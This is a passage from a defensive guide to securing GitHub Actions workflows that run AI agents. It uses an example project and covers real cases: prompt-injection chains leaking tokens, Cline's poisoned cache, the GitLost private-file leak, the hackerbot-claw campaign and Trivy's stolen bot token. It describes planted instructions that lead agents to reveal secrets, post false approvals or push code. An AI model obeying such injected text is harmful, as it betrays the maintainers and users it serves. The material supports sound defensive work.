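| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Give the workflow token only the permissions the job uses | Changes to parts of the project that the job has no reason to touch | Other credentials in the job, and misuse of the permissions that remain |
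| Remove secrets the agent's job doesn't need | Theft of those secrets from this job | The model key, which the harness normally needs |
| Put powerful secrets behind a reviewer | A job reading them before a person agrees | Everything the job does with them after approval |
| Clean the environment of child processes | A command printing a secret it inherited | Tools inside the harness, and secrets in files |
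| Limit network access | Sending data to an unknown server | Comments, commits and any website on the approved list |
| Remove write access to workflow files | An agent creating a new job with more rights | Existing workflows, and build scripts that they run |

A token that a job needs only for labelling can also edit every issue, so Fernlog uses a separate job to apply the labels.

Write access to workflow files is especially risky because an agent that has it can often get the repository's unprotected secrets without finding a flaw in the harness. The Claude GitHub App has this access, but an agent that reviews code or answers issues doesn't need it.

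Requiring a reviewer to approve each run that uses a secret works well for a key that the project uses a few times a month, such as the one for publishing a package. It works badly for the model key, because an agent that answers every new issue would need somebody to approve every run, which would save the maintainer little work compared with answering the issues directly.

The model key will therefore usually stay in the job. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, so that maintainers can revoke one without stopping everything else and can trace unusual use more easily. A spending limit at the provider caps the loss. If the agent reaches its model through a cloud account, that account should only be able to call the model. Wiz advises against running an agent with broad access in the same workflow as a step that leaves a login file behind.

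Network limits are weaker than they sound. Copilot already had a firewall when Guan tested it, but the credentials got out through an ordinary push to GitHub, which the firewall had to allow. Novee's last attack on Claude Code used an approved website. Limiting outgoing connections still blocks the simplest route and forces an attacker to use channels that the maintainers can watch.

GitHub's plans would help with two of these rows. Techzine reports that its March 2026 security roadmap for Actions included scoped secrets, which would narrow where a secret is available, and a firewall for outgoing traffic. GitHub's June preview of rules on who may trigger a workflow doesn't limit what a running job can reach, because those rules apply before the job starts. Maintainers should treat scoped secrets and the firewall as plans until GitHub's documentation shows they are available for their repositories.

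Fernlog's most urgent change is to the review agent. Its app still has write access to the code, left over from when `fernlog-helper[bot]` corrected formatting. The maintainers reduce the app's permissions to reading code and commenting on pull requests. The agent can no longer push small fixes, so it suggests them in its review and the contributor makes them. If somebody misleads the agent after this change, the worst it can do with the app's token is post a false or abusive comment.

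The formatting workflow still needs write access, so the maintainers register a second app for it and keep that app's key out of the review job. They give each agent its own model key with a monthly limit. They also move the package's publishing key into a separate job, which waits for a maintainer's approval and calls no model.

### An agent with only the rights two accounts share

All these measures give the agent the same rights whoever asks for its help. GitLab takes a different approach, which it calls composite identity. The agent has a service account, GitLab's term for a non-human account, and each request is also tied to the person who made it. The agent may do something only if both accounts may do it:

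agent's rights = service account's rights ∩ requesting person's rights

If Fernlog used GitLab, the permissions might look like this:

| Permission | Service account | Contributor | Agent working for the contributor | Maintainer | Agent working for the maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read code | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | Yes | **Yes** |
| Comment | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | Yes | **Yes** |
| Change labels | Yes | No | **No** | Yes | **Yes** |
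| Push to a branch | Yes | No | **No** | Yes | **Yes** |
| Publish a release | No | No | **No** | Yes | **No** |

For the contributor, the calculation is

{read, comment, label, push} ∩ {read, comment} = {read, comment}.

The contributor can't use the agent to push code, however persuasive the request, because GitLab would reject the push. Hardy wanted something similar for the compiler at Tymshare.

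A strict intersection of rights would also block legitimate work. It would have stopped Tymshare's compiler from recording its statistics, which had to go in a directory that customers couldn't write to. Similarly, a triage agent that worked with a stranger's rights couldn't label the stranger's issue. The project would need a separate process with its own rights to apply the labels, and that process could also be misled if it accepted whatever the agent suggested.

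For the maintainer, the calculation is

{read, comment, label, push} ∩ {read, comment, label, push, publish} = {read, comment, label, push}.

Composite identity doesn't reduce the service account's permissions when the requester has all of them too, as maintainers usually do. If a maintainer asks the agent to review a stranger's merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), GitLab treats the maintainer as the requester, even though the stranger wrote the text that may mislead the agent. An instruction injected into that text could then cause the agent to use its permission to push.

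The intersection also covers only permissions that GitLab controls, so it doesn't limit what somebody could do with a model key or cloud login file that the agent revealed. A project that uses composite identity should still keep the service account's own list of permissions short, because that list is the only limit left when a maintainer makes the request.

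## Check what the agent passes on to later jobs and other bots

Limiting a job's permissions restricts what that job can do, but not what other jobs do with its output. Fernlog's triage agent has a read-only token and can't publish anything, but its run saves a cache of dependencies that the release job restores when it builds the package. Someone who misleads the triage agent might change the code that every Fernlog user installs, without access to the publishing key.

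An agent can leave behind labels, comments, files and cached data. Any of these can start a more powerful job or provide input to it, and the person who wrote that job often trusted them because they came from inside the project.

| What the agent leaves behind | What may use it next | Why the later job's author trusted it | Check to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label | A workflow that starts when a label appears | Strangers can't apply labels | Let the agent's workflow apply only labels that start nothing |
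| An edited issue or comment | An agent that a maintainer starts | The text appears under the maintainer's name | Use the text as it stood at the trigger |
| A file or commit | A later stage, or a build from one of the project's own branches | Outsiders can't write there | Pass on only the files the later job needs, and have a person review any code |
| Cached data | Any job on the main branch | It came from the project's own cache | Don't restore caches in release builds |

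To see how far an agent really reaches, a maintainer can add up the rights along these paths:

reach of a job = its own rights ∪ the reach of every job that uses its output unchecked

For Fernlog's triage job, this gives

{read code, save a cache} ∪ {build the released package}.

The maintainers already keep the publishing key in a job that waits for approval. That doesn't help here, because the approver can't see what the cache contained. The maintainers therefore stop restoring the cache in release builds, which makes each release a few minutes slower.

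### How the right to edit issues led to write access

RyotaK describes an attack that chains two workflows a project could easily run together. One sorted new issues from anyone and could write only to issues. The other, which Claude Code Action's setup creates by default, responded when people with write access mentioned `@claude`. Its workflow token was read-only, but the job could also request an identity token.

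1. Maintainers who copied Anthropic's example let any GitHub user start the triage agent. They trusted the job's narrow permissions to keep this harmless.
2. Anthropic trusted the agent's summary of its work enough to publish it with each run. A misled agent could include the workflow token.
3. GitHub trusted whoever held that token to edit any issue in the repository, including one that a maintainer had just opened.
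4. The author of the second workflow trusted issues opened by people with write access. The action checked the maintainer's access, but an outsider could have changed the text by the time the agent read it.
5. Anthropic's server trusted the second workflow's identity token and returned an installation token that could write to code and workflow files.

The person who set up the triage workflow let strangers write under a maintainer's name, which gave them far more power than permission to tidy up issues would have.

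A workflow token expires when its job ends, so for the chain to work, a suitable issue would have to appear and the outsider would have to edit it before then. RyotaK sets out the steps but doesn't discuss this limit or report running the whole chain against a project, so his account is better evidence that the design is flawed than that the attack is easy.

Anthropic broke the chain in two places by turning off the public summary and ignoring later edits. A project can break it earlier, as Fernlog does, by not giving the agent's job permission to edit issues.

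### The compromise of Cline's releases

Cline, the coding agent whose misconfigured triage workflow came up earlier, is a more serious case because somebody did publish an unauthorised release. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent, built on Claude Code Action, to answer new issues. Anyone could start it, and it could run shell commands. The job's only secrets were a token that could read code and write to issues, and the model key.

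The path from there to Cline's releases ran through the cache that GitHub Actions keeps for each repository. Any job on the default branch can read and write this cache, even if its workflow has no caching step.

| Step | Who trusted what | Why it seemed safe | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue to agent | Cline's maintainers trusted strangers' issues as input for an agent with a shell | The token couldn't change code | The agent could run an outsider's code on the runner |
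| Agent's job to cache | GitHub trusted every job on the default branch to save entries | No job can overwrite an entry | GitHub deletes old entries once the cache is too big, so new ones can take their place |
| Cache to nightly release | Cline's maintainers trusted cached dependencies in a job with publishing credentials | The entries came from the project's own jobs | One of those jobs took instructions from strangers |
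| Nightly to normal release | The registries trusted the nightly credentials to publish normal releases | Cline ran the two releases as separate workflows | The registries tie a credential to a publisher or package, not to a workflow |
| Registry to user | Users trusted a new version from Cline's account | Only Cline's team was supposed to publish there | The registry checks the credential, not who is using it |

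Caches had become easier to tamper with a month earlier, in November 2025, when GitHub began removing excess entries as soon as a cache exceeded 10 GB instead of every 24 hours. A single job could then push out the real entries and save replacements within minutes.

In *Clinejection*, adnanthekhan reports testing the first step of the attack in a copy of Cline's repository, with his own model key. Claude ran the outsider's code in every attempt. He inferred the remaining steps from Cline's workflow files and didn't attack its live pipeline, though he had used the cache technique successfully in other research. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, followed up three times without getting a useful answer, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

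*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is Cline's own account of the attack. On 17 February, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. The only changes were a new version number and a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that users hadn't asked for. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. Its code editor extensions weren't affected.

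The token still worked because Cline had deleted the wrong one on 9 February. The next day, an anonymous person emailed adnanthekhan to say they had working credentials. He told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

Nobody has proved that the attacker followed the researcher's attack chain. Cline presents the triage workflow as the cause, and nightly runs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested a tampered cache. But adnanthekhan calls the triage workflow only the most obvious way in, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that the attacker found the researcher's public test before he announced it. If so, the attacker was exploiting the flaw while Cline left the report unanswered.

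The damage is usually put at about 4,000 installations. That number appears in the title of *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, but Cline's account doesn't include one, so the figure should be treated as a rough estimate.

Cline told adnanthekhan that requiring a maintainer's approval for normal releases had reduced its exposure. The requirement can't have reduced it by much, because the nightly credentials could publish the same packages without that approval. adnanthekhan recommends publishing nightly builds under a separate name, with credentials that work only for that name.

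Cline has since stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm token with short-lived proof of identity from GitHub, which would have prevented anyone from using a stolen token a week later. Removing the cache is the more important fix, because short-lived credentials wouldn't stop harmful code inside the release job from publishing during the run.

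### Why a bot's approval isn't a second opinion

Many projects require an approving review before anyone can merge a change into the main branch, so that somebody other than the author looks at it. If the author can get a bot to approve the change, it meets the requirement even though no other person has reviewed it.

In January 2022, long before pipeline agents were common, GitHub (2022) added a setting to stop workflows from approving pull requests. It did so because a user could otherwise merge a change that no other person had reviewed. In May, GitHub (2022) extended the setting to also stop workflows from creating pull requests.

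GitHub's present rules depend on who approves:

| Who approves | Does the approval count? |
|---|---|
| The pull request's author | No, GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own work |
| The person who asked Copilot to write the change | No, somebody else must approve it |
| A workflow using its workflow token | Only if the project allows workflows to create and approve pull requests |
| Copilot's code review | Only if administrators have turned on its approvals |

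According to the documentation for Enterprise Server, GitHub's self-hosted edition, workflows in a new personal repository can't create or approve pull requests by default, while a new repository in an organisation inherits the organisation's setting. In 2022, GitHub left approvals on by default to avoid breaking existing workflows, so maintainers in older organisations should check their setting. It covers only the workflow token, so maintainers have to check separately whether approvals from other apps count.

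Copilot's approvals of pull requests entered public preview in September and are off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Administrators can limit them to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels an approval, as it would a person's. In June, GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* still stated that Copilot's reviews never count, so a maintainer who relies on an older copy may be misled.

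A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had also let Copilot automatically review pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The announcement that Copilot can approve pull requests mentions no exception for changes Copilot wrote. Maintainers who turn on both features should test whether one Copilot agent can approve another's work.

Two reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses one harmful change in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is

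0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

If whatever misleads the first reviewer always misleads the second too, the chance is

0.1 × 1 = 0.1, or 10%,

and the second review has achieved nothing. Two agents that read the same misleading text will probably fall somewhere between these figures. Copilot is also open to influence from the author in a way that a colleague isn't, because it reads its review instructions from the branch under review.

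Fernlog's maintainers leave Copilot's approvals off. A larger project might allow them for documentation, where a mistake does less harm, and require a person's approval for everything else. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that requires approval from a named team for chosen files. If that team consists only of people, a bot's approval can't replace theirs.

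### What a bot can do when branch protection doesn't apply to it

Branch protection requires a change to meet certain rules before it reaches an important branch, such as passing tests and getting an approving review. Maintainers sometimes exempt a bot from these rules so that it can, for example, update the version number on the main branch without waiting for anyone.

The exemption applies to the bot's account, so GitHub would accept any change from that account, even if the exemption was meant only for changes to the version number. Anyone who obtains the account's token can therefore put code on the main branch without a review. If an agent uses the account, so can anyone who misleads the agent.

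This would undo several earlier repairs that work only if outsiders can't change the main branch. An outsider who controls an exempt bot can change the review agent's instructions on that branch and the workflow files that GitHub uses for `pull_request_target`.

Making a bot an administrator can have a similar effect without anyone adding an exemption. GitHub lets repository owners and administrators merge a pull request that nobody has approved. The automation account that Wiz took over in CodeBreach had full administrator rights.

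It is safer for the bot to open a pull request that a person approves. If that is too slow, the exemption should belong to an app that runs only fixed commands and whose key no agent's job can access. Fernlog's formatting app had such an exemption until the maintainers removed it. The app now collects its corrections into one pull request a week.

### Separate proposing from doing

Fernlog's triage agent suggests labels, and a separate job applies them. GitHub Agentic Workflows extends this separation to every change an agent requests on GitHub. GitHub (2026) released it in public preview in June. A maintainer describes a task in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns it into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow with separate permissions for each job.

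GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse its permitted channels. The agent therefore runs in a container without secrets. Even the model key stays outside, in a proxy that passes requests to the model provider. This solves a problem that Fernlog could only reduce with spending limits.

Suppose Fernlog's maintainers rebuild their triage agent on this system. An outsider reports that the library crashes on an empty log file, and the agent drafts a comment asking which version they use. The comment then goes through these stages:

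| Stage | What happens | What the stage can change |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | A job checks whether this account may start the workflow and cleans the issue's text | Nothing on the issue |
| Agent | The agent reads the issue and the code, then submits its comment as a proposal | Nothing; it has read-only access |
| Threat detection | A model in a new container looks for signs that the proposal is malicious | Nothing; it has no permissions |
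| Output checks | Fixed rules check that the workflow allows comments and that the agent hasn't exceeded its limit, then remove secrets and unwanted links | Only the proposal |
| Posting | A separate job posts the comment | Issues |

If the proposal fails a check, the posting job never publishes it. A misled agent can't skip the checks, because it has no credential for posting.

A prompt can't change the output checks' fixed limit of one comment, but those checks can't establish whether the comment is true or belongs in public. The threat detection model can assess the comment's meaning, but an outsider may be able to mislead that model as well as the agent. The posting job still acts on text that a model wrote, the pattern that Wang and colleagues call Prompt-to-Script, so maintainers should declare as few kinds of output as possible.

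A network firewall restricts which outside servers the agent can contact. It doesn't stop the comment, which reaches GitHub through the posting job.

The system also limits what the agent reads. GitHub Next describes integrity filtering, which gives each item one of five levels:

- **merged:** changes that have reached the default branch
- **approved:** content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories
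- **unapproved:** content from contributors, including first-time ones
- **none:** content from people with no history in the project
- **blocked:** content from accounts that the maintainers have banned

The maintainers set a minimum level, and the system hides everything below it from the agent. This filter suits an agent that updates documentation, which can work from approved content alone. GitHub Next suggests the "unapproved" level for triage, which would keep out strangers with no history. Fernlog's agent exists to answer those strangers, so the filter would help it little.

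The filter can also repeat the mistake of trusting text because a bot produced it. It treats content from a built-in list of trusted bots, including Copilot and Dependabot, as approved. Dependabot's pull requests include release notes, so a stranger's words could count as approved too. Maintainers can lower an item's approval level with a disapproving reaction, but somebody has to notice the item first.

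### How GitLost got past the design

A month after the preview opened, Levi's *GitLost* described a leak that researchers at the security company Noma had produced with GitHub Agentic Workflows. A stranger opened an issue, worded as an ordinary business request, in a public repository. The agent read a file from a private repository in the same organisation and posted its contents as a public comment. The researchers tested this on their own repositories, and the leaked file was a project's readme.

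The workflow had four settings that made this possible:

- It started when somebody assigned an issue.
- The agent read the issue's title and body.
- The agent could propose a comment.
- The agent could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

A stranger can't normally assign an issue, but an automated process in the test did so on the stranger's behalf. The person who set up the trigger may have assumed that a colleague had looked at any assigned issue. Levi reports that other triggers worked too, so changing this one wouldn't have been enough.

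The first three settings are normal for an agent that answers issues, but the fourth is unusual because it requires someone to have supplied a credential broader than the workflow token.

Most of the safeguards worked as intended, but the file still leaked. The agent had read-only access, which was all it needed. It proposed one comment, which the workflow allowed. The output checks remove secrets such as keys, so they let the readme's text through. The firewall didn't block the text because it left through GitHub itself. GitHub also had guardrails against this kind of request, but Levi got past them by rewording it.

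The design that GitHub Next describes does include a rule that would have stopped the leak. It gives each agent and item a set of secrecy labels. An agent may read an item only if

labels of the item ⊆ labels of the agent,

and may write to a destination only if

labels of the agent ⊆ labels of the destination.

An agent that can read the private repository has the label {private}. A public issue has no labels, so the second condition would require

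{private} ⊆ ∅,

which is false, and the system would refuse to post the comment. It wouldn't matter how politely the stranger had asked or whether the model had noticed anything wrong. But the system only recorded secrecy labels and didn't enforce the rule. GitHub Next had acknowledged before Noma's report that integrity filtering couldn't prevent leaks between repositories.

Enforcing the secrecy rule in code would block this leak even if the model followed the stranger's instructions. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the researchers said the flaw couldn't be fixed in code, and that GitHub had yet to document it. The researchers are right only in the sense that no patch will make a model immune to persuasion.

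Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's system, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's configuration. Both are partly right, because the maintainer of such a workflow chose to give a public-facing agent access to private code, and GitHub allowed that combination even though its own engineers knew the system couldn't contain it.

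GitHub Next plans to enforce secrecy labels. Until GitHub's documentation confirms that the labels are enforced, maintainers have to keep private content away from any agent that can post in public. The workflow's `repos` setting can limit the agent to one repository or to public ones. The credential should have the same limit, so that a mistake in the setting doesn't give the agent access to private code.

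Fernlog's maintainers could move their triage agent to this system and limit its access to the one public repository. The agent would then have no model key to reveal and nothing private to read. A stranger could still get it to post a wrong or embarrassing comment, which somebody would have to notice and delete.

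## Test the workflow, watch it and respond to misuse

Fernlog's maintainers have changed who can start their agents, what the agents read and what the bot accounts can do. Any of these changes could contain a mistake that doesn't show in ordinary use, like Jupyter's time check that never compared anything. A reviewer finds such mistakes by trying actions that the workflow is supposed to refuse.

### Five tests and their expected results

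The reviewer copies the workflows into a disposable public repository whose only real secret is a model key with a low spending limit. The tests need a live runner because simulators have missed attacks that worked on live runners.

Test text should contain a harmless marker, such as an invented word that the agent would repeat only if the text had influenced it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub, gives a useful rule. Text counts as a test only if it can't do harm and shows that it is a test, for example by asking for an explicit test marker or using a web address that can't receive data. Text that asks an agent to run commands counts as an attack, even if it claims to be a test.

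| Test | Expected result | How a broken check could seem to pass |
|---|---|---|
| An app that is installed only in another repository tries to start the agent | The run stops before the agent starts | The workflow doesn't start for anyone |
| A dependency bot updates an outsider's pull request | The run stops at the author check | The bot wasn't the actor in that run |
| Somebody changes the content after approval | The agent gets the approved version, or the run stops | The change came after the agent had read the content |
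| An outsider's pull request adds an instruction file with a marker | The harness doesn't load the file | The harness loaded it, but the model ignored the marker |
| The agent's job returns a label that the workflow doesn't allow | The next job rejects the label | The model never returned the label |

For each test, the reviewer also does a run that should succeed, because a workflow that never starts would pass all five tests. Fernlog's triage agent is meant to answer strangers, so the maintainers run the first test on the review agent instead, by having the app post the approval comment.

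The last two tests shouldn't depend on the model's behaviour. To test the instruction file, the reviewer checks the log to see which files the harness loaded. To test the label, they replace the agent's step with one that always returns a forbidden value. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, includes a sample workflow from the monitoring company Datadog that suits this test. The workflow accepts three categories and fails if the agent returns anything else.

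A new version of the action or the model can change these results, so the maintainers repeat the tests after each update.

### What a scanner can find in a workflow file

A static scanner is quicker than a live test and can check every change to a workflow. BoostSecurity's open-source scanner, poutine, has a rule for confused-deputy merging that flags workflows that merge a pull request because `github.actor` is a trusted bot. SonarSource has a broader rule, which covers the use of `github.actor` or an equivalent field to protect any sensitive job under triggers like `pull_request_target`. This rule suits pipeline agents better because an agent can do damage without merging anything.

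Both rules examine the workflow file, which doesn't show what rights an app received at installation, whether a bot is exempt from branch protection, or whether anyone has registered a name on an allowlist. Tools that trace text through a workflow, such as TaintAWI, have the same limit, so the maintainers still check these settings by hand.

A scan also helps only if somebody acts on the results. Proulx (2026) reports in *20 Days Later* that on 29 November 2025 poutine identified a vulnerable workflow in Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source vulnerability scanner. The workflow was still there 90 days later, when attackers used it.

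### Who hides text for agents on GitHub

To find out how often people try to mislead agents on GitHub, Nakibly and Babo looked for text that an agent receives but GitHub doesn't display, mainly HTML comments.

They collected every public issue and pull request created between 1 June and 30 September 2026, about 95 million in all. A public archive of GitHub events added about 48 million items, including comments, some from as early as August 2025. They had first tried searching for 3,721 suspicious phrases, but 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms, often ordinary English or people discussing prompt injection. They therefore extracted all hidden text, whatever it said, and narrowed it down in stages:

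| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments searched | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text, after removing markers from known bots | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast language model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Left after removing text from the projects' own templates | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand as meant for an AI agent | 2,281 |

GitHub copies a project's template into each new issue or pull request, so the template's hidden notes look as if the contributor had written them. The researchers compared the hidden text with every version of each project's templates since August 2025. This check removed 60% of the items the stronger model had kept. They then inspected the remaining items one by one, along with the repository and sometimes its code.

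| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct the project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims a task so that others skip it |
| Steer what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request for reviews in Japanese |
| Restrict or expose agents | 345 | 15% | A notice telling agents not to edit a section meant for people |
| Attack somebody else's agent | 43 | 2% | A forged instruction to reveal a token |

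Most of the text came from projects directing their own agents, because agents that share work need a place to coordinate and can all read and write to the same issue thread. In one project, an agent posts a hidden claim on a task, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. If two agents have claimed the task, the one that claimed it first takes it. Owners, members, collaborators and project leads wrote the text in 94% of the findings in this category.

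The 67% share partly reflects a few heavy users, since five projects account for 56% of these findings. But the number of projects using the practice in new issues and pull requests rose from 11 in June to 69 in September.

The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items, but attackers didn't choose targets at random. Twenty-four of the attacks addressed a specific agent run by the project, usually one that sorts issues, and 19 targeted repositories belonging to six large technology companies. Nine named tools or output fields that appear only in the project's workflow, so the attacker must have read it first. The average therefore probably understates the risk to a well-known project with a public triage agent.

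The count leaves out commit messages, instruction files and instructions in plain view. The archive also held only about 2% of GitHub's issue volume by August 2026, so the study probably missed many comments in which agents coordinate. A separate search of the README files in the two million most-starred repositories found four attacks.

### What the study means for false alarms

The stronger model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the researchers confirmed only 32 of these. Another 101 were projects' instructions to their own agents, which can sound like attacks because they also contain commands. The model put the other 11 real attacks in a different category, so somebody who read only the items labelled as attacks would have missed a quarter of the real ones.

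Better models would help, but attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a detector caught all 43 attacks and wrongly flagged only one in every thousand harmless items with hidden text. It would raise about 4,900 false alarms, and the share of its alarms that were real would be

43 ÷ (43 + 4,900) ≈ 0.9%.

An automatic filter can be useful despite these errors because removing a harmless comment usually causes little trouble, but maintainers shouldn't ask a person to investigate every piece of hidden text. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text from outsiders and keeping what the project's own members and bots write. Removing all hidden text would break the project's own markers. Filtering by account age is not a good substitute, because the median attacking account was 2.8 years old.

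Anyone who can comment on a project can copy its markers. The researchers found 47 markers in 10 projects that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attack that copied a real marker, and they didn't test whether the projects' software checks who wrote a marker. A project that uses such markers should accept them only from named accounts. For anything that grants permission, it should use a label or status that only maintainers can set.

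### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public workflows automatically. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. In *hackerbot-claw*, a report from the pipeline-security company StepSecurity, Sharma (2026) lists seven target repositories, including projects from Microsoft and Datadog. Datadog's engineers counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories in the account's activity log.

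Sharma reports in one place that the bot ran its code in at least four of the seven targets, and in another that it was at least six. Most of these attacks exploited older mistakes, such as running a fork's code with access to the project's secrets, accepting commands from any commenter, or putting a branch name directly into a shell command. They didn't involve misleading a model.

Datadog used a system based on language models to check pull requests for malicious code. It raised an alert 33 seconds after the first pull request opened, which brought in the security team quickly, but the pipeline had run the attacker's command 16 seconds before the alert. That command failed, but a second attempt 18 minutes later succeeded. The attacker pushed a new branch and a harmless commit, but Datadog's permission limits contained the damage by blocking changes to the main branch and tags.

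The bot also tried to mislead two agents built on Claude. In a pull request to the ambient-code project, it replaced `CLAUDE.md` with instructions to deface the readme, push the change and post a false approval. The workflow let anyone start the review agent, loaded the contributor's version of the file and gave the job write access to code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the instructions as malicious, refused them and warned the maintainers. It did the same when the bot disguised them as review guidelines in a second pull request. At Datadog, a triage agent refused the bot's instructions in two issues.

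In the ambient-code case, only the model's refusal prevented the false approval, because the reviewer's list of permitted tools allowed comments. As Sharma points out, the list didn't allow the reviewer to write files or push changes, so those parts of the attack would have failed anyway. Pillar Security therefore gives the model slightly too much credit when it calls the refusal the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it ran.

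### Why one refusal isn't a defence

The ambient-code workflow would have failed the instruction-file test, because the harness loaded the contributor's `CLAUDE.md` as guidance. The result was good only because the model did not follow the file's instructions. In GitInject's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had obeyed other instructions placed in the same kind of file.

An attacker can also try again. hackerbot-claw made six attempts on one project in 18 hours, and The Hacker News describes how RyotaK kept refining an issue's text until Claude followed it. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6. If every attempt had the same chance *p* and none affected another, then

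1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.217, so *p* ≈ 0.24%.

A maintainer who tried one attack would see it refused more than 99% of the time, but about one in five persistent attackers would get through. This calculation treats attempts as independent, but real attackers learn from each failure, so the danger may be greater.

Nakibly and Babo gave five newer models imitation tools and replayed against them the 43 attacks the pair had found. Four models never carried out an attacker's instruction, but GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, did so in 8 of the 43 attacks (19%). Small models are a natural choice for triage because triage runs on every new issue. When the researchers removed HTML comments, no model followed any of the attacks.

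The test sampled one response from each model per attack and only approximated the real workflows, so it doesn't predict success rates in live projects. Refusals can also disrupt a workflow. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, so an outsider may be able to stop an agent from handling an issue without controlling the agent.

### How attackers returned to Trivy

The attack on Trivy, the most damaging part of the campaign, shows what can happen when somebody steals a bot's credential, although it didn't depend on misleading an AI agent. At least 33 workflows across Aqua Security's open-source projects used the same personal access token, which belonged to the company's service account, aqua-bot.

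| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27–28 February | Attackers stole aqua-bot's token through a `pull_request_target` workflow, deleted years of releases and made the repository private |
| 28 February onwards | Aqua replaced credentials over a few days |
| 19 March | An attacker used aqua-bot to publish a malicious Trivy release and redirect existing version tags of two GitHub actions to malicious code |
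| 22 March | An attacker published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub and made internal Aqua repositories public |

Accounts of the first theft differ. Sharma attributes it to a hackerbot-claw workflow run on 28 February, while Proulx writes that the theft happened on 27 February and hackerbot-claw tried the stolen token the next day. Robert's timeline, based on the lead maintainer's audit logs, shows unauthorised activity beginning at 12:01 UTC on 27 February, which supports Proulx's account.

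Aqua Security admits in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that its first replacement of credentials was "not fully comprehensive" and left the attacker with some that still worked. According to GitHub's security advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), Aqua didn't revoke all the old credentials at the same time, so the attacker could have used one that still worked to steal the new ones.

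The advisory presents this as a possibility, and nobody has publicly shown which credential let the attacker back in. Proulx first reported that Aqua had never replaced aqua-bot's token, then corrected this. Six consecutive scheduled runs had failed after 28 February and then started working again, which suggested that somebody had changed the token. A researcher's timeline of the attack, ramimac, still lists aqua-bot's role in the attacker's return as unresolved.

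Two other parts of Aqua's account need care. It says the team had contained the March attack by about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, but its list of affected components shows one action serving malicious code until 05:40 the next morning, nine hours later. It also explains in two different ways why one version tag escaped the attack. It first credits GitHub's immutable releases feature, but elsewhere says the attacker left the tag alone because it already pointed to the code they were building on, and warns readers not to rely on GitHub's "Immutable" badge.

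Aqua recommends referring to an action by its full commit SHA instead of a version tag. This would have protected most users of the two actions, but the SHA has to belong to a genuine commit. The attacker's change to Trivy's release workflow used a full SHA that pointed to a forged commit.

### Revoke everything before issuing replacements

Datadog's runbook for a compromised workflow includes questions about which secrets the workflow could access, what its token could do, and whether an attacker could have replaced code or released files. A maintainer with an up-to-date inventory can answer the first two immediately. The inventory should also include the secrets in any other workflow that the stolen credential could change or start.

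Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* advises revoking all the credentials simultaneously before issuing new ones. Suppose an attacker has a bot's token that can change workflows, and a key for publishing packages:

| Step | Replacing one credential at a time | Revoking everything first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers replace the publishing key | Maintainers stop the workflows and revoke both credentials |
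| 2 | The attacker uses the bot's token to obtain the new key | Maintainers check that the old credentials no longer work |
| 3 | Maintainers replace the bot's token | Maintainers repair the workflow that leaked them |
| 4 | The attacker still has a working publishing key | Maintainers issue new credentials with fewer rights |

In the first column, the maintainers have replaced both credentials, but the attacker can still publish. Revoking everything first stops releases and scheduled jobs for a while, so it helps to know in advance what depends on each credential.

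If the maintainers can't revoke everything at once, this order limits the damage:

1. **Credentials that lead to others:** bot tokens, app keys and anything else that can change workflows or settings. Installation tokens may work for up to an hour after somebody deletes an app's key, so the maintainers should suspend the app too.
2. **Credentials that reach users:** tokens for package and container registries, and cloud logins that can deploy software.
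3. **Signing keys:** users must also learn to trust the new key and reject the old one.
4. **Credentials that mainly cost money:** model keys with a spending limit.

Checking that each old credential has stopped working matters because people make mistakes under pressure, as Cline did when it deleted the wrong token.

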